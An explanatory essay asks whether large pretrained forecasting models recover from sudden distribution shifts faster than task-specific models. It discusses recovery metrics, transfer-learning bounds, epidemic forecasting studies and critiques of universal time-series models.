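# Do Large Pretrained Models Adapt to Shocks Better than Task-Specific Models?

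## What a shock is and how adaptation to it is measured

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past data, for estimating something not yet known. A shop might use one to forecast next week's sales from the day of the week, the season, its prices and its recent sales. The rule works as long as new cases resemble old ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is now used on. Much of this shift is gradual, as when a neighbourhood ages or tastes change. A shock is a sudden distribution shift, such as one caused by a pandemic, a policy change or a market crash. The moment it occurs is called the change point. If the shock causes a lasting change in the process that generates a time series (a sequence of measurements over time), statisticians call that change a structural break.

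Forecasters traditionally built each model from the data of a single task. Many now use large models pretrained on broad collections of data. Researchers disagree about whether this broad training helps in a shock, that is, whether pretrained models lose less accuracy than task-specific models or regain it sooner. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because researchers compare and measure different things.

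### The models and their opponents

A foundation model is a model pretrained on broad data and then used for many tasks, with or without further training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats this generality as the defining trait. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. Time series foundation models, such as Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, are pretrained on many numerical series so that they can forecast new ones. Zero-shot use means applying a foundation model to a new task without changing its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Fine-tuning means training those weights further on data from the task.

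A task-specific model is trained only on data from its task. It may be a neural network or a classical statistical model with a few parameters.

A claim that a foundation model beats "the task-specific model" in a shock can mean several things, because some task-specific models are much harder to beat than others. Suppose a shop fitted its sales model last autumn and a pandemic arrives in March. If nobody updates the model, it keeps applying last autumn's link between Saturdays and high sales, and beating it proves little. The same model refitted every night on the newest figures is much harder to beat, and refitting takes little computation. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper that argues against universal forecasting models, that training a small linear model on a few hundred recent points often takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A simple rule such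 as "repeat the last value" needs no refitting at all, and it catches up with a jump in level after a single observation.

*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled test to show how much competing methods can differ. It generates panels of 300 artificial monthly series, each with 144 observations, and a copy of each panel in which the level jumps once, by three times the series' median standard deviation. The two versions are identical up to the jump, so any difference in forecast error comes from the jump alone. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months. Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS, a classical exponential-smoothing method, is fitted to the entire history. NHITS, a neural network, here takes only the 18 observations before the forecast as input. The table gives each method's error without a jump, then the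 error that a jump adds, according to how long before the forecast it happened. Errors are mean absolute scaled errors, which divide a forecast's absolute error by the average error of the seasonal naive rule on past data.

| Age of the jump at the time of the forecast | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump (total error) | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 1 month | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
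| 6 months | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 18 months | 0.000 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 36 months | 0.000 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 72 months | 0.000 | +0.070 | +0.005 |

No foundation model took part. But imagine one whose added error, six months after the jump, is 0.5. Set beside NHITS or seasonal naive it adapts impressively; set beside AutoETS it is slow. The best method in calm conditions, NHITS, is also the worst hit by a fresh jump. (Its figure at 18 months is shaky, with a standard error of 0.229 across five repetitions.)

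### Kinds of shift

X denotes a model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. Yang and colleagues follow the usual practice of classifying shocks by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has changed.

A pandemic produces covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at once. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. The shop has fewer visitors and more online orders than ever before, but a given number of visitors and orders still brings in the same takings. Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. Days on which flour sells out go from rare to common, but a sell-out day looks the same in the records as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Two hundred visitors now spend twice as much as they used to, because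 each household shops once a week and buys enough for the whole week. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) uses an older pair of terms, virtual drift for a change in P(X) and real drift for a change in P(Y|X).

An outside intervention is a different kind of shock. If the government orders shops to close on a Monday and nothing in the sales history up to Sunday points to the order, a model that reads only that history cannot predict Monday's zero sales. Dai and colleagues argue that much of what is called concept drift is an unobserved intervention of this kind. They cite a bound from earlier work showing that the error of any forecaster relying on history alone has a floor proportional to the size and variance of the hidden intervention. They admit that this can look like a tautology, but defend it as an answer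 to the belief that enough pretraining data can replace knowledge of the event. For measurement, the timing matters more than the bound. Every history-only model fails on Monday, whatever its pretraining. By Wednesday the closure shows in the sales figures, and models can begin to differ in how well they adapt.

Whether a shift counts as a covariate shift or a concept shift also depends on what the shop records. If the data include a column for "open by law", the closure is a covariate shift, because that column takes a value that was absent from the model's training data. Without that column, the closure is a concept shift, because the same inputs, such as a Monday in March, now lead to a different outcome.

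In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) warns that naming a shift helps only if the part that is supposed to stay stable does. Zhao splits a model's error in new conditions into its error in the old ones plus a term for the effect of the change, and traces that effect to three sources. The new inputs may lie where the old data had no coverage, the outcomes may follow a different rule, or the model may have relied on a shortcut that held only in the old data. For example, the shop's model may have used road traffic as a stand-in for passing customers, but in the pandemic the traffic is delivery vans. With no restriction on how the new conditions relate to the old, a model can be perfect on everything seen so far and arbitrarily bad afterwards, so no method, pretrained or otherwise, is safe against every shock.

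### Four ways of coping

A model can come through a shock in four ways.

1. It already covers the new case. Its training data held something similar, perhaps an earlier epidemic or another shop's closure, and the old weights give good predictions at once.
2. It adapts from context. New data in the model's input change its predictions while its weights stay fixed. For a language model the new data may be a few worked examples placed before the question; for a forecaster they are simply the latest observations.
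3. A person or an automatic procedure updates its weights. Fine-tuning does this on a batch of new data. Test-time training does it for each new case, with a small self-supervised exercise before the prediction.
4. Its owner rebuilds it, throwing away the old fit and estimating a new model from data collected after the change.

Only prior coverage works without any observations from after the change point, so its benefit appears as a smaller loss at the moment of impact. The benefits of context, updating and rebuilding can appear only in how fast the error falls afterward. The boundaries are not strict. A specialist with frozen weights still adapts from context if its inputs include last week's sales, because its forecasts change with those inputs.

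Haug and colleagues also distinguish between passive adaptation, which adjusts the model continually, and active adaptation, which retrains it after a detector signals a change. The two can interfere with each other, as Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. They studied an Adaptive Random Forest, a collection of decision trees that adjusts its leaves with every observation and can also replace trees with new ones grown in the background. After a shift, adjustments to the leaves of existing trees removed 98.6% of the temporary rise in error, while the first tree replacement accounted for only 0.71%. Accuracy could recover so fast that too little evidence accumulated for detectors based on the model's errors to signal a change.

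### Loss on impact, time-to-recovery and total excess error

Tracking how a model adapts to a shock requires measuring its error at every step. The standard procedure for sequential data is test-then-train, in which each new observation first tests the model and only then becomes available to update it. E(t) is the resulting error at step t, t_I is the change point, and E_baseline is the model's average error over a stable period before t_I.

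Loss on impact is the rise in error when the shock arrives, E(t_I) − E_baseline. Time-to-recovery is the number of observations after the shock until the error returns to its pre-shock level. Total excess error is the sum of E(t) − E_baseline over the whole episode. Minato and colleagues measure essentially the same quantity and call it an error "volume".

An example shows how the three measures differ. A series sits at level 0 and jumps to 10. One forecaster predicts the average of the last 20 observations, and another predicts the average of the last 4. If we ignore noise for now, a window of w observations, with k from after the jump, gives a forecast of 10k/w and an error of 10(1 − k/w). Both forecasters start with an error of 10, so their loss on impact is identical. The error falls to 1 or less after 18 observations for the long window and after 4 for the short one. The excess error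 summed over the episode is 105 for the long window and 25 for the short one.

The short window is less accurate in calm times. If each observation carries independent noise with variance σ², an average of 4 has noise variance σ²/4 and an average of 20 has σ²/20. The next observation's own noise, which no method can remove, adds σ² to both, so the expected squared errors in calm conditions are 1.25σ² for the short window and 1.05σ² for the long one. Which forecaster is better overall depends on how often jumps come. A jump of 10 adds 530 more to the long window's total squared error than to the short window's, while noise adds 0.2σ² more to the short window's at every observation. With σ = 1, the long window is better overall if jumps are more than 2,650 observations apart. With σ = 5, it is better if they are more than 106 apart. A forecaster that recovers faster can therefore be worse overall,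 and a study that covers only the weeks after a crash will make the fastest-adapting method look better than it is.

Haug and colleagues measure the damage as the mean error in a window of W steps after the change minus the mean error in an equal window before it. The choice of W matters a good deal. With W = 1 the two moving averages tie at 10. With W = 20 they score 5.25 and 1.25, because the window now takes in most of the recovery. The same mixing happens, more strongly, in the figure that most comparisons report, an average error over a long test period with a shock somewhere inside it. An excess of 10 that lasts five days and an excess of 1 that lasts fifty add the same amount to that average, though a shop with perishable stock would not regard them as equal. (Effective robustness, a measure common in image recognition, is about the size of the loss and is silent on its duration.)

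Experiments confirm that size and duration do not always go together. *Characterizing Concept Drift*, a 2015 paper, abruptly changed the relation between input and class in 100 synthetic data streams and tracked several learning methods.

A larger change always brought a larger immediate jump in error, but the effect on recovery time depended on the method. Some methods took longer to recover after larger changes, and some took the same time whatever the size. One method, which relies on a drift detector, recovered much faster from the largest change than from changes half or three quarters as big. A plausible reason is that larger changes are easier to detect.

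Theoretical work also separates recovery time from accuracy after recovery. *DriftSurf* (2020) presents an algorithm that tries out a second, reactive model when it detects a possible change, and may switch to that model. The analysis gives a high-probability bound on recovery time after an abrupt shift by adding the steps spent trying out the second model to the steps spent in the normal state before recovery. Accuracy after recovery has its own guarantee, which has to allow for the chance of a needless switch.

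### The time-to-recovery formula and its defects

Dai and colleagues want time-to-recovery to replace zero-shot accuracy as the main yardstick for forecasting models. Their definition is

TTR = min{k : E(t_I + k) ≤ E_baseline},

where k counts whole steps from 1 upwards. The idea is older than their paper. Haug and colleagues gave almost the same formula under the name "drift restoration time", and Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, had earlier built an experimental framework around recovery. The formula is simple and answers a question that a user would ask. It also has faults serious enough to reverse a ranking.

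TTR compares each model's error with that model's own error before the shock, so a poor model has an easy baseline to regain. For example, if a series jumps from 0 to 10, the error of a forecaster that always predicts 10 falls from 10 to 0, and it scores a perfect TTR of 1 without having adapted to anything. The test by Sprangers and colleagues contains a more realistic example. Seasonal naive is back at its baseline by 18 months after the jump, while AutoETS still has a small extra error at 72 months and, on a strict reading, has never recovered. Yet AutoETS has the lower total error at every interval after the jump, if the rows of the table are added: 0.957 against 2.152 at six months, and 0.877 against 1.012 at 72 months. Using the same error threshold for all models, or comparing their total error over the same period, avoids this problem.

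The formula also counts one lucky step as recovery, because it compares the error at a single step with an average. If the moving-average example has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the 20-observation forecaster has a slightly better than even chance of meeting the criterion within four steps, while its forecast is still off by 8 on average. Dai and colleagues concede that a volatile model may recover by chance, and propose a companion measure, Intervention Recall, which is the share of true breaks that a system flags within a short tolerance window. This remedy is doubtful, because a moving average adapts without flagging anything, and the Adaptive Random Forest adapted too quickly for detectors monitoring its errors to register the change. Requiring the error to stay low for several steps, or averaging it over many series before applying the threshold, deals with luck more directly.

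A noisier new regime causes the opposite problem. If the shock doubles the standard deviation of the noise, even a forecaster that knows the new level exactly will permanently have twice its former average error. Once averaging has removed the lucky steps, no model recovers, and the measure cannot distinguish an excellent model from a useless one. A calmer regime makes every model appear to recover quickly. Shaker and Hüllermeier avoid this by changing the target for recovery. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes their method, which gradually blends one stable data stream into another. They measure recovery time from when performance drops below 95% of what the model achieves on the old stream alone until it rises above 95% of what it achieves on the new stream alone. They also record the maximum performance loss, the deepest shortfall below the worse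 of those two levels. The method requires knowing how the model performs on the new regime alone. A simulation supplies that figure, but for a real pandemic the nearest substitute is a model fitted afterwards to the whole of the new period.

Some episodes have no recovery time because the data end or another shock arrives before the error comes down. Leaving these episodes out of the average recovery time favours the models that most often fail to recover, so a fair comparison also includes the share of episodes in which the model did not recover.

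All of these measures need a known change point. Without one, as Haug and colleagues stress, nobody can tell whether a swing in performance reflects a shift, noise or an unstable model, and few real data sets record when the change happened. The date of a closure order is in the official record, but customers may have started staying at home two weeks earlier. Moving t_I back to that earlier date adds two weeks to the recovery time of every model that had not yet recovered when the order came, and it may remove the first days of the decline from the baseline.

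## The case that broad pretraining speeds recovery

Data from after a shock are the most useful for adapting to it, but at first they are scarce. A shop that reopens under pandemic rules has years of sales records from before the change and perhaps a week from after it. Supporters of pretraining argue that what a model has learned elsewhere can make up for this shortage. With the next pandemic in mind, Miller, Aldosari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* that foundation models acquire knowledge that can serve new problems "before extensive training data becomes available". *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, a perspective article, makes a similar case for one general model of infectious disease that users could fine-tune to a new setting "with minimal data".

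Three arguments support this view. First, broad data contain many past breaks, so a new one may resemble something in the training data, which would reduce the initial loss of accuracy as well as speed recovery. Second, a pretrained model starts with a useful prior about which patterns are plausible, so it needs fewer new observations. Third, a zero-shot model has no weights fitted to the task's old regime, so it can begin to recover without retraining.

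### Many past breaks

A task-specific model learns only from the breaks in its own history, and a short history may contain none. Epidemics are an extreme case, because major outbreaks are rare even when researchers pool the records of every disease. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a foundation model entirely on simulated outbreaks, totalling more than 400 million days. Their simulator varies how a disease spreads, how it progresses and how authorities intervene, then adds the under-reporting and delays found in real records.

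Mantis forecast the early COVID-19 epidemic in US states with no further training, and its average error was 0.65 times that of a rule that repeats the latest value. Two standard task-specific models did worse than the rule. SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, had 1.08 times the rule's error. An LSTM, a type of neural network, had 1.37 times the rule's error, although Dudley and colleagues retrained it at every forecast date.

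This is the best evidence for the argument from past breaks, but other results in the same study limit what it shows. An ensemble of dozens of expert forecasts, assembled for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, scored 0.66. UMass-MechBayes, a statistical model built on the equations of contagion, scored 0.67. Knowledge of how epidemics work seems to have helped, whether it came from simulations or from an expert's equations. Chronos and TimePFN, two general forecasting models, did so poorly in the team's tests that they do not appear in the results table, so general pretraining apparently did not help. Mantis also had the benefit of hindsight, since its designers built the simulator after the pandemic, while the expert teams submitted their forecasts during it. All these figures are average errors, so they do not measure how quickly any model recovered.

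A cleaner test of breadth keeps the type of model the same and changes only its training data. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind most foundation models, to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states. Training on synthetic outbreaks gave more accurate forecasts than training on historical respiratory diseases alone, and training on both worked best.

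Real epidemics can also serve as pretraining data. In *PEMS*, Kamarthi and Prakash (2023) pretrained a transformer on records of 11 diseases, including measles, polio and smallpox, but not COVID-19. In one pretraining task, they hid the values around each series' peak and trained the model to fill them in, because new variants, policy changes and sudden outbreaks often show up as peaks. They then fine-tuned the model each week on all the data available so far. It beat the previous best models by 2–12% on COVID-19 deaths.

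Their results for typhoid, which is usually rare but breaks out suddenly, show how much the gain from pretraining depends on the comparison model. Pretraining cut the model's average error from 5.61 to 3.76. But MICN, a task-specific network with a different design, reached 3.86 without pretraining.

If pretraining helps because it includes past breaks, including more of them should help more. In *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025), accuracy gains grew with the amount of pretraining data. *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated data used to train Mantis, reports that health agencies in several countries already use Mantis.

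### Fewer quantities to estimate

The argument from a useful prior can be stated mathematically. Suppose the shop predicts its daily takings from a weighted sum of 100 inputs, such as prices, weather and recent sales, and a shock changes the weights. Let d be the number of unknown weights, s² the variance of the noise that no model can predict, and n the number of observations since the shock. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ordinary least squares estimates each weight with an error variance of about s²/n. Summing over the weights gives an excess error, meaning the expected squared error beyond the noise, of about s²d/n.

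Now suppose that pretraining on thousands of other shops shows that the weights move together in k = 5 patterns. One pattern might raise all the weights linked to weekends, and another all those linked to promotions. If the new regime is a different mixture of the same patterns, the shop has to estimate only five numbers instead of d. The excess error is now about s²k/n + b, where b is the error that remains because the five patterns do not fit the new regime exactly, and which more data from the shop cannot reduce.

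The table gives the excess error for d = 100, k = 5 and s² = 1.

| Observations since the shock | Learning from scratch | Pretrained, b = 0.05 | Pretrained, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| 1,900 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.151 |

A task-specific model trained from scratch needs 1,000 observations to reach a target error of 0.1. If b = 0.05, the pretrained model needs only 100, and the task-specific model doesn't overtake it until 1,900. If b = 0.15, the pretrained model never reaches the target, so it never recovers. But it still has a lower error than the task-specific model for the first 633 observations after the shock, which is more than a year and a half of daily data.

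(These formulas are approximations, and they flatter the task-specific model when n is close to d. For Gaussian inputs the exact excess error of learning from scratch is s²d/(n − d − 1). The target then takes 1,101 observations from scratch, against 111 for the pretrained model with b = 0.05.)

The formula for the pretrained model simplifies a proven result. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) studies regression tasks whose weights all lie in the same r-dimensional space, where r corresponds to k. Its method estimates that space from earlier tasks, then fits r numbers to n observations from a new task. With noise variance 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in the new weights is at most of order δ² + r/n, where δ bounds the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true spaces. Learning the new task alone gives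 an error of order d/n.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, independently proved a similar bound. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the result beyond linear models. They proved that once a model has an accurate shared representation, the amount of data it needs for a new task depends only on the complexity of the task-specific part. In this general setting, the error bound falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

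If the earlier tasks are varied enough, δ² is of order dr²/n₁, where n₁ is the total number of pretraining observations. With d = 100 and r = 5, reducing δ² to 0.05 takes roughly 50,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is far fewer than the 400 million simulated days used to train Mantis. On a problem of this size, a large pretraining set would make δ negligible, and nearly all of b would come from the mismatch between the old tasks and the new regime.

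The variety of the earlier tasks matters as well as the amount of data. If those tasks show only four of the five patterns, no amount of data from them can reveal the fifth. This connects the theory to the argument from past breaks, because the learned patterns are more likely to cover the next break if they come from a wide range of earlier ones.

*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) dropped the assumption that all tasks share exactly the same space and let the spaces differ by up to h. When all the tasks fit this description, the squared error of the paper's best method has a floor of order h², which corresponds to b. But the floor applies only while sharing helps. The paper's methods do about as well as learning each task alone even when the spaces are quite different. A forecaster can therefore start with the pretrained model and switch to a task-specific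 one at the crossover of 1,900 observations.

### What has to survive the shock

The argument depends on the tasks sharing a structure that survives the shock. If customers start hoarding flour and the other shops' records show nothing like hoarding, b may be large. Nobody can measure b when the shock hits, because that requires the missing data.

The theory makes several other demanding assumptions:

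- The inputs must behave in familiar ways. Tripuraneni and his co-authors assume that they have the same distribution in every task. Du and colleagues require only that the inputs in earlier tasks varied in every direction in which the new ones vary. A closure order that changes an input for the first time violates even this weaker condition.
- The observations must be independent, whereas one day's sales usually resemble the previous day's. A hundred consecutive days therefore tend to contain less information than a hundred independent observations.
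- The model must know when the shock happened, because n counts only observations from the new regime. Any older data left in the fit pull the estimates towards the old weights.
- Something must actually estimate the k numbers. In the proofs, a regression does this. A zero-shot model has to do the equivalent from its context, and *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that transformers able to handle a change at an unknown time do exist.

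The comparison also uses a weak baseline, since few forecasters would estimate 100 weights from scratch with 100 observations. Most would choose a model with perhaps five parameters, whose excess error also has the form 5s²/n + b. Pretraining then helps only if its b is smaller, meaning that its five directions fit the new regime better than the ones the forecaster chose.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the linear theory in simulations with d = 100 and r = 5. The transferred patterns clearly reduced the error when every task, including the new one, had 25 observations. But when each earlier task had only 5 observations and the new task had 2,500, they did much worse than a regression that ignored the earlier tasks.

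On real epidemics, the saving in data was much smaller than the tenfold saving in the worked example. Kamarthi and Prakash found that their pretrained model typically needed 60–80% of the training data to match or beat the best alternatives, a saving of 20–40%. This figure is for training data in general, not for observations since a shock.

### No fitted weights to go stale

After a shock, the owner of a task-specific model has to notice the change, wait for enough new data, and then retrain, check and redeploy the model. Until then, the old weights keep producing forecasts. Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *CLOUDADV*, argue that a zero-shot model avoids this delay because it "has no fitted parameters to become stale". They work on cloud computing, where the workloads on rented virtual machines can change without warning. The argument is strongest for an operator with many machines,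 who would otherwise have to maintain a separate model for each.

CLOUDADV is a system that forecasts each machine's processor and memory use and recommends what size to rent. Bell and colleagues tested it on about 196 days of records from seven machines. In a simulation, its recommendations cut the monthly bill by 52.9%, from about $1,503 to $708. The machines it moved to a smaller size would have been too small at most 1.5% of the time.

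These savings provide little evidence about recovery from shocks, or even about zero-shot forecasting. The recommended sizes are the most common choices across forecasts from Chronos-2, which is zero-shot, and TSMixer, a small network trained separately for each machine, and the two models led to similar recommendations. Six of the seven machines used about 10% of their processor capacity or less on average, so almost any reasonable forecast would have led to a smaller size.

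The forecast errors are a more direct comparison. For processor use one day ahead, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute scaled error of 0.92, against 1.26 for TSMixer. For memory over the monthly horizon, TSMixer was better, with 2.67 against 3.28. TSMixer was trained on the earlier part of each record, so its weights could easily have become outdated, yet it was still more accurate in some of the comparisons. Bell and colleagues did not mark change points or measure recovery times, and they acknowledge that they treated drift only conceptually.

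The argument also has a logical gap, because avoiding the delay of retraining does not guarantee a quick response to new data. A model with no weights fitted to the old regime avoids that delay, but it can still receive old data as input. Bell and colleagues gave Chronos-2 all the available history, up to the model's limit. Just after a shock, almost all of that history comes from the old regime, and the model has to discount it. Seasonal naive has no fitted weights either, yet it took more than six months to recover from a jump in the *SynForecast* test.

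### A large early lead that shrinks

If the three arguments hold, a pretrained model should have a large lead soon after a shock, and the lead should shrink as new data accumulate. In the formulas above, the lead over learning from scratch is s²(d − k)/n − b, which reaches zero at n = s²(d − k)/b. More noise makes the lead last longer. If s² doubles in the worked example, the lead reaches zero at 3,800 observations instead of 1,900. A closer match between the pretraining data and the new regime also makes the lead last longer, because it reduces b.

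The pretrained model's lead should also be larger over a task-specific model that nobody has updated than over one refitted every night. The lead should be small, or even negative, when nothing in the pretraining data resembles the new regime.

This pattern holds only partly in ordinary forecasting data. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), pretrained models dominated on 16 of 30 data sets, while classical methods won early on six and caught up late on eight.

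How long the pretrained model's early lead lasts depends on how often new data arrive. The task-specific model in the worked example would catch up after 1,900 observations, which would take about 32 hours with one observation a minute, as in the cloud records, but 158 years with monthly data, as in much economic forecasting.

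## The case that it does not

How long a pretrained model keeps its early lead depends on b, the error that remains because patterns from the pretraining data do not quite fit the new regime. Dai and colleagues argue, in effect, that b will be large for a universal forecasting model, one pretrained on series of every kind. They see time series as a data format rather than a domain with its own laws, so they think a model trained on all series learns little that helps with any particular one. They prefer small models fitted to recent data, with a controller that monitors outside events and chooses among the models.

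### A format without common laws

They draw a comparison with images. An edge in a photograph obeys the same laws of optics whether it outlines a cat or a car, and a cat shifted to the left of the frame is still a cat. A transformation that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as this shift, is a symmetry. Symmetries reduce the number of examples a model needs, because a model that respects this one can learn to recognize cats without seeing them in every position.

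A time series records values over time but not what produced them. Traders cause a spike in a share price, while the heart's electrical activity causes one in an electrocardiogram. A model of all domains can rely only on the symmetries that every domain shares. Dai and colleagues argue that the rules of different domains conflict, so the only symmetry they share is the identity, the transformation that changes nothing. The model can then learn only general patterns common to its training data, such as smoothness and periodicity, so it acts like a moving average that takes far more compute. Dai and colleagues call this the generic filter hypothesis.

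At least one symmetry does seem to survive. If the shop records its takings in cents instead of euros, the right forecast is 100 times as large, and the same goes for voltages and vibrations. Many forecasting models exploit this by rescaling each series, forecasting, and converting the result back. (There is a price. A model that rescales everything can no longer tell that a body temperature of 40°C is a fever.)

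More importantly, knowledge can transfer without any exact symmetry. In the linear theory described earlier, the tasks needed less data because they shared five patterns of weights, not because of any symmetry. Transfer needs only some tendencies that hold across many domains, such as levels persisting and weekly cycles repeating.

Dai and colleagues also appeal to a result from control theory: every sequence of observations is the output of some linear system, so a universal model can never rule out a sequence as invalid. But the result doesn't show how likely each sequence is, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Image models work well even though a camera with a faulty sensor can produce pure static, because such images are rare.

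The symmetry argument would also rule out general language models. No obvious transformation preserves meaning in recipes, legal contracts and computer code alike, yet models trained on all three handle each well.

### How much data a universal model would need

Dai and colleagues use the missing symmetry to show that a universal model needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^d training examples to reach an error of ε, where d is the number of values in its input. For a single series with 100 days of history and ε = 0.1, that is 10^100 examples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

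The bound describes a worst case, in which the right forecast may change arbitrarily from one region of possible histories to the next. The same bound applies to a task-specific model that takes the same 100 days as input, because d is the same. That model avoids the worst case by assuming some structure, for instance that tomorrow's sales are a weighted sum of past sales. A pretrained model can also avoid it if it learns a structure from its training data that holds widely enough. If the histories that occur in practice vary in only five important ways, the same formula gives 10^5 examples.

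Their own example of a difficult series shows how far the worst case can be from practice. They point out that share prices come close to a random walk, which no rule can compress. A random walk without drift can produce any sequence of values, but the best forecast of it is the last value, which takes no training. Randomness therefore limits the accuracy of any forecast without making the best forecasting rule hard to learn.

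Dai and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no algorithm beats another on average over all possible problems. But forecasters face only some of those problems, and the theorem would apply equally to any task-specific model.

### The same numbers from different processes

The case is more persuasive when the history is short. Dai and colleagues give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could come from a random walk that drifts upward or from a controlled system approaching a target, such as a room heating up to its thermostat setting. The two processes are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same observations, so a model that receives only the numbers cannot tell them apart and has to hedge between them.

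Suppose the target is 10 and the controller closes a ninth of the remaining gap at each step. Starting from 1, it would produce 1, 2, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4. These shrinking steps match the example only roughly, though noise could hide the difference. From 5, the drifting process should reach 6 at the next step and the controlled one 5.6, so guessing the wrong process adds an error of only about 0.4. Ten steps ahead, the two forecasts are 15 and 8.5. If both processes are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 11.7, which is off by 3.3 whichever process is real.

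Someone who knows that the series comes from a thermostat can choose a model that levels off at the target. Specialists do have this advantage, but it comes from the person's knowledge rather than from fitting a model to one task. AutoETS, the automatic classical method in the *SynForecast* test, would also have to select between a continuing trend and a flattening one from the same five numbers. The ambiguity also fades as data arrive. Five steps later, the drifting process would be near 10 and the controlled one near 7.2.

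A universal model might avoid the problem by containing specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to one or a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such a model could cover everything in all the domains, rather than only what they share. Observational equivalence limits this approach because the router receives the same ambiguous numbers as the experts.

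But their own proposal needs something similar, a controller that recognises the current regime and chooses a forecasting model for it. That could make the controller a universal model in effect. They reply that recognising a regime is far easier than generating a forecast. If so, the router's job is easier too. The main difference between the two designs is that the controller gets news and other outside data, while the router gets only the series. That difference supports giving models more information, whether they are general or specialised.

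### An error floor for every history-only model

The "autoregressive blindness bound" comes from Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*. Two of its three authors also wrote the paper by Dai and colleagues. In the linear case, they describe the future of a series as

X_f = A·X_h + B·U,

where X_h is the history, U is an outside intervention, and B measures how strongly the series responds to it. U has mean μ and covariance Σ, and it is independent of the history. For any forecast f(X_h), the error is

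[A·X_h + B·μ − f(X_h)] + B·(U − μ).

A better model can shrink the part in square brackets to zero, but no function of the history can reduce the remaining part. By independence, the two parts do not offset each other on average, so the covariance of the error is at least BΣBᵀ.

For example, suppose the shop takes 100 a day when it is open, and one-day closure orders fall at random on 1% of days. The history-only forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 99 every day. That error is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, and no amount of training data will lower it.

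The proof puts no restriction on f. It applies to both a billion-parameter transformer and a five-parameter regression that the shop refitted this morning, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

Dai and colleagues describe the floor as proportional to the magnitude and variance of the intervention. In Xu and colleagues' linear formula, it depends only on the intervention's variance and the strength of the response. An intervention of the same size every day adds nothing to the floor, because the forecast already includes its average. For nonlinear systems, their simplified formula uses the slope of the response at the average intervention. It can overstate the floor when effects level off, as when a shop has closed and has no more sales to lose.

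The assumption of independence matters more for real shocks. Governments close shops because infections are rising, and central banks raise interest rates because inflation is rising. If the history contains these clues, part of the intervention is predictable and the error floor is lower. A model pretrained on many past epidemics might then have an advantage over one fitted to a single shop's records.

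The proof also treats each intervention as a new random draw, but a lockdown may last for months, and only its start is missing from the history. The bound therefore applies to the loss when a shock hits, not to how long a model takes to recover. Any model can get below the bound if it receives information about the intervention, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasters that receive the future values of such outside factors.

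### Whether scaling helps only with familiar data

Dai and colleagues accept that larger models have lower errors but attribute the gain to memory. In their view, a large forecasting model is an efficient lookup table of past patterns, which fails when an intervention has no precedent. This view implies that making a model larger mostly improves its forecasts of data like its training data, as we would expect if broad pretraining taught it nothing general.

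They name one study that supporters of scaling rely on, and its results mostly favour the supporters. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, pretrained transformers with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters on up to 17 billion data points from seven domains. They then tested the models on held-out data from the same collection (familiar data) and on data sets from outside it (unfamiliar data). Their two main measures were the likelihood, which reflects how much probability the forecast gave to what happened, and the average percentage error. The table shows whether forecasts improved more on familiar or unfamiliar data.

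| What the researchers increased | Gain by likelihood | Gain by percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About equal | Larger on unfamiliar data |
| Computation | About equal | Larger on unfamiliar data |
| Amount of training data | Larger on familiar data | Larger on unfamiliar data |

Accuracy improved more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data in only one of the six cells. Doubling the training data cut the percentage error to about 90% of its previous value on unfamiliar data and 97% on familiar data. If the trend held for ten doublings, the errors would fall to about 35% and 74% of their original values, respectively. The pretrained models also beat exponential smoothing on unfamiliar data once they had about 3 million parameters, which is some evidence against the idea that they are only versions of such filters that use more compute.

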